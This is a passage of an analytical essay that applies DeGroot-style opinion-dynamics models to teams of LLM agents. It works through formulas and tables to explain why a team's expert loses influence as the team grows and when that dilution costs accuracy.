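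Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, produced something close to a fixed d with language models. They ran groups of Qwen2.5-7B agents on puzzles whose clues were split among the members, and on Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to unmask a hidden adversary. A setting called attention width controlled whose messages each agent read. At a narrow width, almost everyone read the same central agent. The experimenters made that agent confidently wrong on the puzzles and made it the adversary in Werewolf. They write that "a larger network does not dilute a captured hub", since accuracy collapsed at every size they tried, from 8 to 24 agents on the puzzles and from 6 to 16 in Werewolf.

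This result shows that the dominant member of a group of language models could still do harm as the group got larger. But the experimenters chose who read whom, so we can't tell from it whether agents left to themselves would keep listening to one source as their team grew. The result also concerns accuracy, so influence can only be inferred.

Liu and colleagues give each source a score and weight it in proportion to that score raised to the power 1/β, where β is the attention width. If the central agent's score is r times everybody else's, its weight among N sources is k/(k + N − 1), with k = r^(1/β). This is the curve for an expert who counts k times as much as each other source, so adding sources still dilutes its weight in principle. With r = 2 and 24 sources, the central agent has 98% of the weight at β = 0.1 (k = 1,024) and 8% at β = 1 (k = 2). Liu and colleagues then show each agent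 only the top sources that together make up 90% of its weight, so at β = 0.1 the agent would read only the central agent. Their theorem that a narrow width keeps influence concentrated has the same qualification, because the width it requires gets narrower as agents hear more sources.

### What a limited number of rounds changes

These results all describe where a team ends up if it talks for long enough. Pappu and colleagues stopped their teams after four rounds, when an expert can have little influence even if it has a great deal in the long run.

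To follow the process round by round, let a(t) be the share of the expert's own current opinion that traces back to its starting opinion, and let s(t) be the corresponding share for each non-expert. At the start a is 1 and s is 0. Each round then changes them as follows:

a(t+1) = (1 − e)a(t) + e s(t)

s(t+1) = d a(t) + (1 − d)s(t)

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that the difference between a and s is multiplied by 1 − d − e in every round. With a little algebra this gives

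s(t) = π_E [1 − (1 − d − e)^t]

After one round, s equals d. The non-experts have reacted only to the expert's opening position, so the expert's flexibility has not yet affected s.

If all the rows of the weight matrix W are identical, as they are with equal weights or when everyone counts the expert k times, then d + e = 1. The factor 1 − d − e is then zero, and the whole team reaches its final opinion in the first round because everyone computes the same average. This factor is one of the eigenvalues of W, which determine how fast disagreement dies out. Yazici and colleagues note that the second-largest eigenvalue is zero only when all agents hear one another and the rows of W are identical.

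Iteration matters most when the expert never moves. Then e = 0 and the expert's long-run influence is 1 in a team of any size, provided the non-experts give it any weight at all. But after t rounds, the expert's share of the non-experts' average opinion is only

1 − (1 − d)^t

If each non-expert gives equal weight to all members, so that d = 1/N, four rounds bring this share to 0.94 in a pair, 0.68 in a team of four and 0.41 in a team of eight. The share is lower in larger teams because the non-experts give more of their weight to one another, even though the expert concedes nothing. It reaches 0.9 after four rounds in a pair, about eight in a team of four and eighteen in a team of eight.

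The table compares the expert's influence under the different assumptions. "Long run" is the expert's influence weight, π_E, and "four rounds" is the expert's share of the non-experts' average opinion after four rounds.

| Assumption about the weights | Long run, N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | Four rounds, N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
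| Everyone counts the expert three times | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Self-weights 0.8 (expert) and 0.4, rest shared equally | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Fixed shares, d = 0.4 and e = 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Expert never moves, d = 1/N | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.41 |

The respected expert and the merely self-confident one have the same influence in the long run, but after four rounds the self-confident one has less influence than the respected one in the larger teams. High self-weights slow convergence, especially when each non-expert divides its remaining weight among more colleagues.

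Bullo, Fagnani and Franci (2019), in *Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect*, study this problem in general. An agent's weight in the group's average opinion after t rounds is the average of its column in W^t. For the expert who never changes its opinion, this weight is 0.97, 0.76 and 0.49 in the three team sizes, now that the average includes the expert's own opinion. They prove that a growing crowd can lose its dependence on single members in the long run but not in any fixed number of rounds, or the reverse. Influence can also peak early. For example, an expert who gets half of every non-expert's weight but keeps only a tenth of its own has a share of 0.50 in the non-experts' opinions after one round and 0.36 in the end.

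If too few rounds were the main reason for expert dilution, longer discussions should reduce it. Pappu and colleagues report in a footnote that their trends "remain consistent" with additional discussion rounds. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because they don't say how many rounds they added. A team of eight with an immovable expert would still be at 0.66 after eight rounds, and its expert would still seem badly diluted compared with a pair's.

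### Speaking in turn

In the model so far, all agents update at the same time. In the experiments by Pappu and colleagues, agents took turns, so those later in a round responded to agents who had already updated.

Updating is still linear when agents speak one at a time, as long as the weights are fixed. The agent who speaks replaces its opinion with a weighted average, and the other opinions don't change. A round is a series of these steps, so every opinion at the end of it is still a weighted average of the starting opinions. The expert's influence is therefore still well defined, but it now depends on which agents spoke and in what order.

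Speaking first is a disadvantage in the model, because the first speaker moves towards a colleague who has not yet moved. For example, in a pair with equal weights, the expert ranks the heating unit 12th and its colleague ranks it 4th. If they update at the same time, both move to 8. If the expert speaks first, it moves to 8, and the colleague then averages 4 and 8 and moves to 6. If the colleague speaks first, it moves to 8, and the expert then moves only to 10.

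Elboim, Peres and Peretz (2022), in *The Asynchronous DeGroot Dynamics*, analyse a version of the model in which each agent updates at random times, independently of the others. The agents still reach consensus, but its value is random. The π-weighted average of the opinions stays constant in expectation, so an agent's influence averages π_i over many runs, though it can vary a good deal between them. With equal weights, their bounds on the variance imply that the expert's influence has a standard deviation of 0.35 around its mean of 0.50 in a pair, and of 0.12 around 0.125 in a team of eight. A researcher estimating π_E from the final opinions of a few small teams would have to allow for this variation.

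The result changes when agents take turns, each speaking once per round. In a pair, averaging over the two possible orders turns d into d(1 − e/2) and e into e(1 − d/2), which favours the expert whenever d is larger than e. When everyone counts the expert three times, taking turns raises the expert's average long-run influence from 0.75 to 0.81 in a pair, from 0.50 to 0.56 in a team of four, and from 0.30 to 0.34 in a team of eight. With equal weights it stays at 1/N, since no agent differs from any other. An expert who never moves also gains influence faster when agents take turns, reaching an average share after four rounds of 0.78 instead of 0.68 in a team of four, and 0.55 instead of 0.41 in a team of eight. The expert's influence still declines with team size, but somewhat more gently.

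A fixed speaking order would be a more serious complication. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) finds that when agents act in sequence, their order creates an asymmetry that prevents most natural networks from learning the truth. Pappu and colleagues drew a new order each round, so no agent had a lasting advantage from its position.

The shared transcript raises another issue, because it also contains everyone's earlier positions. An agent might give some weight to what the expert said two rounds ago as well as to what it says now. With fixed weights on old messages, final opinions are still weighted averages of the starting ones, but the current opinions alone no longer determine the next ones, as the DeGroot model requires. (Agents that keep returning to their own starting opinions are the subject of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which a later section takes up.)

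### Deference and flexibility

The quantities d and e correspond fairly well to the behaviours that Pappu and colleagues counted in their transcripts. They based their labels for these behaviours on a philosophical debate about authority. According to the preemption thesis, associated with Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, a layperson who recognises a real expert should let the expert's judgement replace their own. The alternative is to weigh the expert's opinion against all the other evidence.

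In the model, epistemic deference means d = 1, since a non-expert replaces its own judgement with the expert's. Integrative compromise means d is between 0 and 1. The expert holds firm if e = 0 and gives way if e is positive. Full deference by the non-experts doesn't guarantee the expert full influence, because the formula gives 1/(1 + e) when d = 1. If the expert gives half its weight to its colleagues, it ends up with two thirds of the influence even though they all copy it in every round, because it has also been adopting some of their opinions.

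Only the ratio d/e matters in the long run, so an expert gains as much influence from becoming half as flexible as from having colleagues become twice as deferential. This may help explain why, in two of the three exercises, the team's shortfall was about as strongly correlated with experts giving way as with non-experts proposing compromises.

A larger team dilutes its expert's long-run influence only if d/e falls as members join, either because the non-experts give the expert less weight or because the expert gives its colleagues more weight in total. In the three-agent team with the heating unit, each non-expert gave the expert 0.4 and the expert gave each colleague 0.1. If those weights stay the same as the team grows, e is 0.1 in a pair, 0.3 in a team of four and 0.7 in a team of eight, and the expert's influence falls from 0.80 to 0.57 to 0.36. If the expert instead divides a total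 of 0.2 among its colleagues, its influence stays at 0.67 at every team size. Averaging does not imply that an expert will behave in the first way, although it is easy to imagine, since an expert in a team of eight faces seven possible critics and a long transcript of their objections.

In the DeGroot model, the "compromise pressure" hypothesis from Pappu and colleagues means that e rises or d falls with team size. This is a reasonable conjecture about how language models assign weights, but it isn't part of the model, so it also needs its own evidence.

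Getting that evidence would require measuring, separately for each team size, how far each non-expert moves towards the expert when it speaks and how far the expert moves towards the non-experts. Counting labelled messages would not be enough, because a team of eight has seven non-experts who might propose compromises and a pair has only one, so the number of compromises would rise even if d stayed the same. The strict prompt that told agents to copy the expert's ranking offers another test. If it works by pushing d towards 1 and e towards 0, teams of two, four and eight that use it should all finish close to their expert.

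## When losing the expert's influence costs accuracy

A team becomes less accurate if its expert loses influence to agents who all make the same mistake. If their mistakes differ, the errors partly cancel, and a large enough team can be more accurate than its expert.

### Shared errors and independent errors

Suppose the heating unit belongs in 12th place. The expert puts it there, but every non-expert puts it 2nd, so the non-experts share an error b of 10 places. Together they hold 1 − π_E of the influence, which makes the team's final error

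(1 − π_E)b

If everyone gives the expert three times the weight of any other member (k = 3), the expert's influence π_E is 0.75, 0.50 and 0.30 in teams of two, four and eight. The team's answer is then off by 2.5, 5 and 7 places. As more members join, the error approaches 10, which is what it would be without the expert.

Now keep the same weights but let the agents' errors be independent and zero on average, as in the formula from Como and colleagues, where the expected squared error is the sum of π_i²σ_i². Let the expert's error have variance 4 and each non-expert's variance 100, so that a typical non-expert is five times as far off. The expert's influence is 3/(N + 2) and each non-expert's is 1/(N + 2), so the team's expected squared error is

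[9 × 4 + (N − 1) × 100]/(N + 2)²

This is 8.5 in a pair and peaks at three members. It then falls to 9.3 in a team of four, 7.4 in a team of eight, 4 at 20 members, which equals the expert's own, and about 1.8 at 50. The expert has lost exactly as much influence as before, but this time the larger teams gain from it.

Some dilution is desirable when errors are independent. The best weights are then proportional to 1/σ², so this expert should count 25 times as much as a colleague. Its ideal influence still falls from 0.96 in a pair to 0.78 in a team of eight, because seven rough estimates together contain some information. Como and colleagues prove that a team can reach these ideal weights without central direction if each agent keeps adjusting its self-weight to make its own final estimate as accurate as possible. But agents must know how accurate everyone is. The expert would also need a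 very high self-weight, about 0.98 if the non-experts have a self-weight of 0.4 and everyone divides the rest equally among their teammates.

Real errors are usually partly shared. Let ρ be the correlation between any two non-experts' errors, and keep the expert's error independent of theirs. Averaging over the non-experts removes only the part they don't share, so the expected squared error becomes

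4π_E² + 100(1 − π_E)²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/(N − 1)]

| Correlation between non-experts' errors | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | 9.3 | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 11.0 | 11.6 | 10.5 |
| 0.3 | 8.5 | 14.3 | 20.0 | 27.9 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 26.0 | 49.4 | 88.8 |

The benefit of independence is easily lost, since a correlation of only 0.03 is enough to make the team of eight worse than the pair. In a very large team the error approaches 100ρ, so with any correlation above 0.04 the crowd never becomes as accurate as this expert.

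### When large crowds become accurate

Golub and Jackson proved that when errors are independent, everyone's long-run opinion converges to the truth as a society grows if and only if the influence of the most influential agent goes to zero.

Both directions follow from the error formula. Suppose no agent's error variance exceeds some limit v. Since the influence weights sum to 1, the sum of π_i²σ_i² is at most v times the largest influence weight, so it goes to zero if that weight does. Conversely, an agent whose influence weight stays at or above c adds at least c² times its own variance to the sum, however large the team grows.

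The theorem describes a limit, so it is a poor guide to a team of eight. If the expert in the independent-error example keeps an influence of 2/3 at every team size, the expected squared error in a team of eight is 3.4, less than half of the 7.4 that the team gets when the expert is diluted. The permanent contribution from the expert's own error starts to matter only in much larger teams, and at 50 members the diluted team is slightly more accurate (1.8 against 2.0). A permanently influential expert therefore improves accuracy in most teams that anyone would build, even though it is bad for a crowd in the limit that the theorem describes.

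Golub and Jackson also point out that whether agents reach the truth does not depend on how quickly they reach consensus. With equal weights, a team agrees after one round. If every agent instead has a self-weight of 0.99, agreement takes hundreds of rounds, but the influence weights and the final opinion stay the same. Fast agreement among LLM agents is therefore not evidence that they listened to either the right agent or the wrong one.

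Their condition also depends on everyone starting with an opinion. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) studies networks in which some members start without one, and the long-run opinion may then reflect only a fraction of the available information. If only the expert started with an opinion, that opinion would end up with all the weight. But a language model asked for a private ranking will normally produce one, however little it knows, and these guesses dilute the expert's influence.

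### How often language models make the same mistakes

Nearly all the evidence suggests that language models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random choice would give 13%, and 60% of the time on the second, where it would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after allowing for company and, where the data were available, architecture and size.

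These percentages are not values of ρ, because some questions have a tempting wrong answer and the percentages don't measure how large an error is. A third dataset comes closer to measuring ρ. In it, 20 models gave numerical ratings of how well applicants fitted a job, and Kim and colleagues compared these with human ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. That is probably too high, because an error in the human rating makes every model's rating look wrong in the same direction. Still, independence would be a good approximation in the example above only if the estimate were too high by a factor of twenty.

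Newer evidence supports this. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions, six of which all four models got wrong. The sample is small, and at least one of its tests for shared wrong answers is not statistically significant, but the models tended to be confident in the mistakes they shared. In DeGroot averaging, a confident non-expert is likely to keep a high weight on its own answer and give the expert less.

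All these studies compare different models, but two thirds of the Moon teams were four copies of one model. The non-experts in such a team also had the same information, so their private rankings could differ only because of randomness in the model's text generation. Their errors should therefore be closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top row.

Discussion can add to the agents' shared error, whereas in the DeGroot model all error is present in the initial opinions. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had groups of 25 agents discuss contested topics for ten rounds, and also ran the same agents alone, each seeing only its own earlier replies. The variance in the solo agents' positions fell by 44% on average, so they drifted towards similar views without hearing from one another. The groups ended with less variance than the solo agents in 98 of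 108 comparisons, and in 53 runs every agent that still took a side took the same one. The topics had no correct answer, so the study could not measure accuracy. On a factual question, a drift shared by all copies of a model would act like an increase in b during the discussion.

### A ceiling on the expert's influence

The errors in the Moon exercise are probably shared, so we would expect diluting the expert's influence to reduce accuracy there. But the error scores can give at most a partial answer to whether that influence was in fact diluted.

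Suppose a team really does average its members' rankings item by item, using the influence weights. For any one item, the averaged position cannot be further from the correct place than the weighted average of the members' own distances. (In mathematical terms, absolute distance is convex.) Adding up over all the items gives

team error ≤ π_E × expert error + (1 − π_E) × non-expert error

where the non-expert error is the average of the non-experts' private errors, weighted by their influence. If the non-experts do worse than the expert, rearranging gives a ceiling:

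π_E ≤ (non-expert error − team error)/(non-expert error − expert error)

In a hypothetical team where the expert's error is 15, the non-experts' is 30 and the team's is 24, the expert's influence is at most 6/15, or 0.4. It equals 0.4 if the members' errors on each item are all in the same direction. If some of the errors cancel, the expert's influence is smaller, because cancellation accounts for part of the drop in error from 30 to 24.

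The ceiling on the expert's influence holds for averaged positions, but a team has to turn these back into a ranking, and the ceiling can fail at that step. Suppose the expert ranks two items correctly, a non-expert reverses them, and the expert has an influence of 0.4. The average positions are 1.6 and 1.4, so sorting puts the items in the wrong order and the team's error is as large as the non-expert's. The formula would then give a ceiling of zero, below the expert's actual influence of 0.4. With fifteen items these effects partly even out, but a low ceiling is still only rough evidence of low influence.

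Pappu and colleagues give no figures for the non-experts' private errors, which appear only as part of the average member's score in their charts, so the Moon expert's weight can't be estimated reliably. They do note in the preprint that larger teams come closer to the performance of their average member. If a team's error equals that average, the ceiling on the expert's weight is exactly 1/N, whatever the non-experts' errors are. So if a large team is averaging, the closer its performance comes to its average member's, the closer its expert comes to having no more say than anyone else.

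### What three team sizes can distinguish

When everyone errs in the same direction, the team's shortfall against its expert is 1 − π_E times the difference between the non-experts' error and the expert's. Each assumption about the weights predicts how the shortfall grows. The table scales the predictions of four assumptions to match the 10.6 points that Moon teams of four lost when they knew who their expert was. The last column gives the private error the non-experts would need for each assumption to hold.

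| Assumption about the weights | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | Non-experts' error required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 7.1 | 10.6 | 12.4 | 29 |
| Everyone counts the expert three times | 5.3 | 10.6 | 14.8 | 36 |
| Fixed shares, d = 0.4 and e = 0.2 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 47 |
| Expert never moves, d = 1/N, four rounds | 2.1 | 10.6 | 19.6 | 48 |

The experiment rules out the third row, in which team size makes no difference. The other rows are much harder to tell apart, partly because the size test seems to have used few runs. Pappu and colleagues report the Moon correlation of 0.59 as significant at the 0.01 level but not at 0.001. With the usual test, that implies at most 27 runs across all three sizes, or about nine for each.

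The spread among the thirty teams of four suggests a standard error of about 2.4 points for an average of nine runs, and about 3.5 points for the difference between two such averages. From a pair to a team of eight, the shortfall should grow by 5.3 points with equal weights and by 9.5 if everyone counts the expert three times. Those predictions are only 4.2 points apart, so chance could easily hide the difference. A straight line with no theory behind it would probably fit just as well. With an immovable expert, the predicted rise is 17.5 points, which even this small experiment might distinguish from the rise under equal weights.

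Testing larger teams would help distinguish the three rising curves, which predict shortfalls of about 14, 19 and 29 points in a team of thirty. Looking up the non-experts' private errors would be easier, since the experimenters must already have them. An error near 29 would support equal weights, while one near 48 would be strong evidence against them.

### What naming the expert should have changed

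It is tempting to count the persistence of the size effect after the team learns who the expert is as evidence against averaging. But the DeGroot model doesn't predict that naming the expert will remove the effect. If naming makes everyone count the expert k times as much as other members, then with shared errors the rise from a pair to a team of eight is

b[7/(k + 7) − 1/(k + 1)]

Growing from two members to eight adds 0.375b to the shortfall when k is 1, 0.45b when k is 3, and 0.375b when k is 7. So a team that counts its expert seven times can lose as much accuracy from this growth as a team that weights everyone equally. A higher k should still lower the overall level of error. In a team of four, the shortfall falls from 0.75b to 0.5b to 0.3b as k rises from 1 to 3 to 7.

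On the Moon task, naming the expert didn't reduce the error, so there is no sign that it increased the expert's influence. Almost any theory could then explain why the size effect persisted. The student election task is a better test, because the announcement reduced the error but the size effect remained. A moderate increase in k would produce both results.

Larger teams can't be falling behind merely because the expert is harder to identify in a bigger group, since these teams were told who the expert was. The agents also can't have been deferring completely to an expert who held firm, because such a team would match its expert at every size.

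### The saboteur as a second test

The saboteur's small effect is harder to explain with DeGroot averaging. The method ignores the quality of opinions, so a lone agent that never changes its opinion should eventually win everyone over, even if it is wrong. A determined saboteur should therefore have brought the Moon teams close to the worst possible ranking.

The argument that four rounds are too few only partly defends the model. A saboteur whose ranking is the reverse of everyone else's has no effect on the sorted result until its share of their opinions passes one half. Under the model with equal weights, an immovable saboteur passes that mark within four rounds in teams of two and four, but not in a team of eight. When agents take turns, as they did in these experiments, it would usually pass the mark in the team of eight too.

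For the saboteur's share to stay below one half after four simultaneous rounds, each honest agent must give it a weight of less than 0.16. Such low weights are possible, and running longer discussions would be an easy way to test this explanation. At a weight of 0.05, the saboteur would have a 19% share after four rounds and would look harmless, but its share would pass one half in the fourteenth round. If teams are still unharmed after thirty rounds, something other than the shortness of the discussion is protecting them.

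Another possibility is that the saboteur gave way. Pappu and colleagues don't report whether it stuck to its ranking throughout the discussion. If it compromised like everyone else, and all agents gave each other equal weight, it would have only a quarter of the influence in a team of four, too little to change the sorted ranking. Equal weights would then explain why the saboteur did no harm, why naming the expert didn't help on the Moon task, and why large teams perform like their average member. This is the simplest version of the averaging explanation, but it requires the expert to give way too, and the expert in the heating-unit transcript did not.

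The most plausible reply for these two exercises is that agents gave the saboteur little weight because its arguments were bad. This reply is also the most damaging to a simple version of the model. The expert's corrections are subtler than the saboteur's absurd claims, and a non-expert cannot easily judge them. A weight matrix can represent this difference with a small entry for the saboteur and a larger one for the expert. But nobody can set those entries before hearing the arguments, so the model no longer predicts who will have influence.

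Agents might also have discounted the saboteur because it was alone and far from everyone else, regardless of its arguments. Experts are often in the same position, so teams would discount them too. To separate the two possibilities, an experimenter could give the saboteur a plausible ranking that is as far from the non-experts' ranking as the expert's is, but in the wrong direction, and instruct both the saboteur and the expert never to change their rankings. If teams move much further toward the expert than toward the saboteur, they are responding to the quality of the arguments. Equal movement toward both would support the averaging explanation, since the test could easily have gone the other way.

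## What sets the weights, and whether they stay fixed

The DeGroot model takes its weights as given. In a team of language models, the weights seem to depend on the question, how confident each agent is and the wording of the prompt. The model can account for differences between questions by using a separate weight matrix for each one. But if the weights change during a discussion, no single matrix can describe that discussion.

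### Confident agents have more influence

*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (Bause, Niederle and colleagues, 2026) fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model to teams of five agents that discussed questions for five rounds, with every agent reading all the others. Each team consisted of copies of a single model, either GPT-5.4 Mini or one of two Qwen2.5 models. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Pro (300), BBQ, a test of social bias (300), and CommonsenseQA (100). In every round, each agent gave an answer, its reasoning and a probability for each option. Some teams got prompts that made their members differ, for example by casting one as a mathematician and another as a careless student.

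When fitted with separate parameters for each question, the model had a mean squared error of 0.00198, so its probabilities were typically about 4 percentage points from the stated ones. This gap ranged from about 2 to 8 points across the combinations of LLM, prompt and dataset.

The fit is close but easy to overrate. For each question, every agent has five free parameters (its pull towards its starting opinion, its self-weight and three for how it divides the rest among four colleagues) and makes only five updates. Most teams also reached consensus, after which even a forecast of no change would be accurate. Bause and colleagues don't describe a test on rounds left out of the fit. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* gives a reason to run one, because some of its discussions left the convex hull and no Friedkin–Johnsen fit can reproduce them.

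The fitted parameters varied widely between questions, and on any one question most of the influence belonged to one or a few agents. Confidence was the best predictor of which agents these were. Bause and colleagues measure it by how concentrated an agent's starting probabilities are, from 0 for an even spread to 1 for complete certainty. Both an agent's absolute confidence and its confidence relative to its teammates mattered. A statistical model using confidence, initial agreement and a few other variables explained about 70% of the variation in influence. It also predicted whether a given agent would be the most influential with 90% accuracy, though always answering "no" would be right about 80% of the time in a team of five.

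Initial agreement mattered mainly because agents who started out with the majority were less likely to change their minds. Among those who started in the minority, the confident ones held out more often. The assigned roles changed influence too, so an agent's apparent confidence probably counts alongside the confidence it reports. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), a peer's reasoning had more influence than its bare answer, and the reader's change of mind was often settled before it had written any reasoning of its own. (The next section looks at how much the wording of a message matters.)

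Bause and colleagues also report that stubborn agents, those with a strong pull back to their starting opinion, become the most influential. This follows partly from the arithmetic of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which an agent's long-run influence is a product that includes its pull, g_i. An agent with no pull therefore ends up with no influence if any other agent has a pull.

When pulls are small, long-run influence is also a poor guide to influence in a short discussion. Suppose two agents have pulls of 0.01 and 0.001 and otherwise average their opinions equally. The first eventually has 91% of the influence, but only 51% after five rounds. This matters in practice because teams that reach consensus usually have small pulls. Bause and colleagues left out the 4% of cases where the calculation was most unstable, but their influence scores still describe a discussion that never ends. Their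 finding about confidence is safer, because confident agents also received more weight from other agents in each round.

### A team as a router

In machine learning, a mixture of experts combines several models, using a component called a router to set how much each contributes to a given answer. Bause and colleagues argue that a team of agents works like this, except that its discussion acts as an untrained router, so which agents have more influence varies from question to question. A team with the same influence weights for every question would be an ordinary weighted average of its members.

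They use this idea to work out when a team beats its best single agent. The measure of error is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the correct answer. The team does better if

specialisation gain + diversity > routing regret

The specialisation gain is how much the error would fall if the best agent for each question replaced the best overall agent. Routing regret is the extra error from giving influence to agents who are not the best on a given question. Diversity is the influence-weighted spread of the agents' opinions around the team's average, and it reduces the team's error because averaging cancels some of the agents' errors.

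For example, suppose two kinds of question are equally common. Agent A has an error of 0.2 on the first kind and 0.8 on the second, while agent B has 0.9 and 0.3. A has the lower average error, at 0.5. Choosing the right agent every time would reduce the average error to 0.25, so the specialisation gain is 0.25. If the team follows only one agent on each question, diversity is zero, and each wrong choice adds 0.6 to the error on average. The team therefore beats A if it follows the right agent more than about 58% of the time.

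A Moon team is much worse off because its expert has the best information about every item, which leaves little to gain from specialisation. If the expert is exactly right and all the non-experts share an error b, the regret is (1 − π_E)b² and the diversity is π_E(1 − π_E)b². The diversity is smaller than the regret unless the expert has all the influence, so the team can at best match its expert. This may explain why teams of different models can beat their best member on a set of benchmark questions while the ranking teams do worse than theirs.

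The evidence that routing improves accuracy is mixed. Bause and colleagues compared each discussion with a weighted average that used the same weights for every question, tuned for accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, the discussion scored higher in 11 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. On CommonsenseQA, it scored higher in only one, with three ties, and on BBQ the two methods were about even. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

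Routing by confidence doesn't prevent expert dilution either. As one possible rule, Bause and colleagues suggest making influence proportional to e^(βC), where C is an agent's confidence and β controls how strongly the team favours confident members. If the expert's confidence exceeds each colleague's by Δ, this gives

π_E = k/(k + N − 1), with k = e^(βΔ)

This is the same curve as for a team that counts its expert k times.

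An expert's influence can shrink as the team grows even without averaging, if the team follows its most confident member. Suppose each non-expert has a 10% chance of being more confident than the expert, independently of the others. The team then follows the expert 90% of the time in a pair, 73% in a team of four and 48% in a team of eight. The decline would be slower among copies of one model with the same information, because their confidence probably rises and falls together. Averaged over many runs, this pattern looks like gradual dilution. Single runs should reveal the difference, because each team would end at one member's ranking instead of somewhere between the members' rankings.

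### Selecting an answer or compromising

The teams that Bause and colleagues studied mostly settled on the view of one or a few members, while the Moon teams compromised. An obvious explanation is the answer format, since teams can average ranks but not answer options.

The answer format cannot be the whole explanation, because the agents in the multiple-choice experiment also reported probabilities. An agent sure of B and a colleague sure of D could both have moved to 50% on each, but the teams mostly didn't compromise this way.

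Bause and colleagues' instructions may have encouraged agents to switch answers or keep their own rather than compromise. The agents were told to update their answer if they found the others' reasoning valid and to keep it if they still thought it correct. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, told theirs to "combine others' messages with your previous opinions", and some of those teams followed DeGroot averaging closely. But Moon teams compromised even though their prompt told them not to, so instructions don't fully explain when agents compromise either.

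The kind of question could also matter. A multiple-choice question often depends on one fact or calculation, and an agent that sees its mistake has no reason to move only halfway. The place of a heating unit in a survival ranking depends on several considerations, each of which might justify moving it a little. An experimenter could separate this effect from that of the answer format by giving a Moon team four complete rankings, one of them the expert's, and asking it to choose one. If the team still fell short by as much as before, the availability of intermediate ranks could not explain the shortfall.

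Multiple-choice answers can also make it hard to tell whether a team is averaging. Suppose the expert gives the correct option a probability of 90% and each non-expert gives it 30%, with the rest on one wrong option. A team that averages these probabilities and picks the likelier option is right whenever the expert's influence is above one third. If everyone gives the expert three times the weight of each non-expert, teams of two and four answer correctly but a team of eight does not, even though the expert's influence falls only gradually as the team grows. Distinguishing a team that averages from one that follows a single member therefore requires the agents' probabilities as well as their answers.

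### Estimating a weight matrix

If agents state opinions as numbers, researchers can estimate the weight matrix that best reproduces the discussion. He and colleagues did this with teams of five who talked for 20 rounds about an invented person called Noah. The agents began with views from strongly positive to strongly negative, and a separate model scored the sentiment of each message. For each team, the researchers chose the matrix W that minimised the squared difference between x(t+1) and Wx(t), summed over all rounds.

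In teams made up of one model, the average self-weight ranged from 0.14 for Mistral Large to 0.34 for Qwen2.5. It was 0.24 for GPT-4o mini, one of the two models in the Moon teams. Equal weighting of all five members would give a self-weight of 0.20, so on the whole these agents did not weight their own last message heavily. This would dilute an expert's influence, but the agents had been prompted to behave this way, and no opinion about Noah could be right or wrong.

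The fit was almost perfect for DeepSeek V3 and worst for Mistral Large, whose squared error was more than a hundred times as large. But a good fit doesn't guarantee that the individual weights are right, because once the agents agree, further rounds contain almost no information about who influenced whom, and many different weight matrices fit equally well.

Estimates of influence can be fragile, as in the case of a team of five different models. Solving πW = π for the published DeGroot matrix gives Mistral Large 36% of the influence, Qwen2.5 32% and the other three models the rest. He and colleagues also ran the same team with a prompt that kept each agent's starting opinion in view, and fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen model. That fit gives Mistral Large nearly all the long-run influence, because it is the only model with a sizeable pull towards its starting opinion. A new run with a new prompt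 would probably change the estimates somewhat, but with only one discussion of each kind, we can't tell how much of the difference is real.

Liu and colleagues instead imposed a weight matrix by choosing which messages the agents could read, and they printed each sender's weight beside its message. The only parameter they estimated from the agents' behaviour was each agent's pull towards its starting opinion. They then compared the group estimate that the matrix predicted with the one the agents reached in a numerical estimation task.

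The predictions explained 74% of the variation in the group estimates, while the plain average of the starting opinions explained 28%. The actual estimate rose by 0.88 for each one-unit rise in the predicted estimate. So language models can come fairly close to averaging with given weights, though we can't infer from this what weights they would choose themselves.

Liu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far the agents' opinions can differ from the model's prediction, and the limit held in all 254 cases they checked. This success is less informative because they calculate the limit from the largest one-step error observed in the same discussion, so it would hold for any agents, including ones that ignored each other.

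The wording of the prompt affected the weights. In some runs, Liu and colleagues told agents to keep substantial weight on their own reading of the facts and move only partly towards the others. The median pull towards the starting opinion was 0.75 in those runs, compared with 0.39 over all their runs. The prompt that told Moon teams to copy the expert may also have changed the weights on the expert.

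### Setting the self-weight from outside

Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, varied self-weight directly. Groups of seven agents judged the truth of 448 claims checked by the website Snopes. After each round, a program combined an agent's verdict with its neighbours' verdicts, weighted by the confidence each agent had reported, and set the agent's new verdict to the side with more weight.

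A parameter α controls the balance. It multiplies the agent's own verdict, while 1 − α multiplies each neighbour's, so α is not itself a self-weight in the DeGroot sense. If all agents are equally confident and an agent has m neighbours, its self-weight is

α/[α + (1 − α)m]

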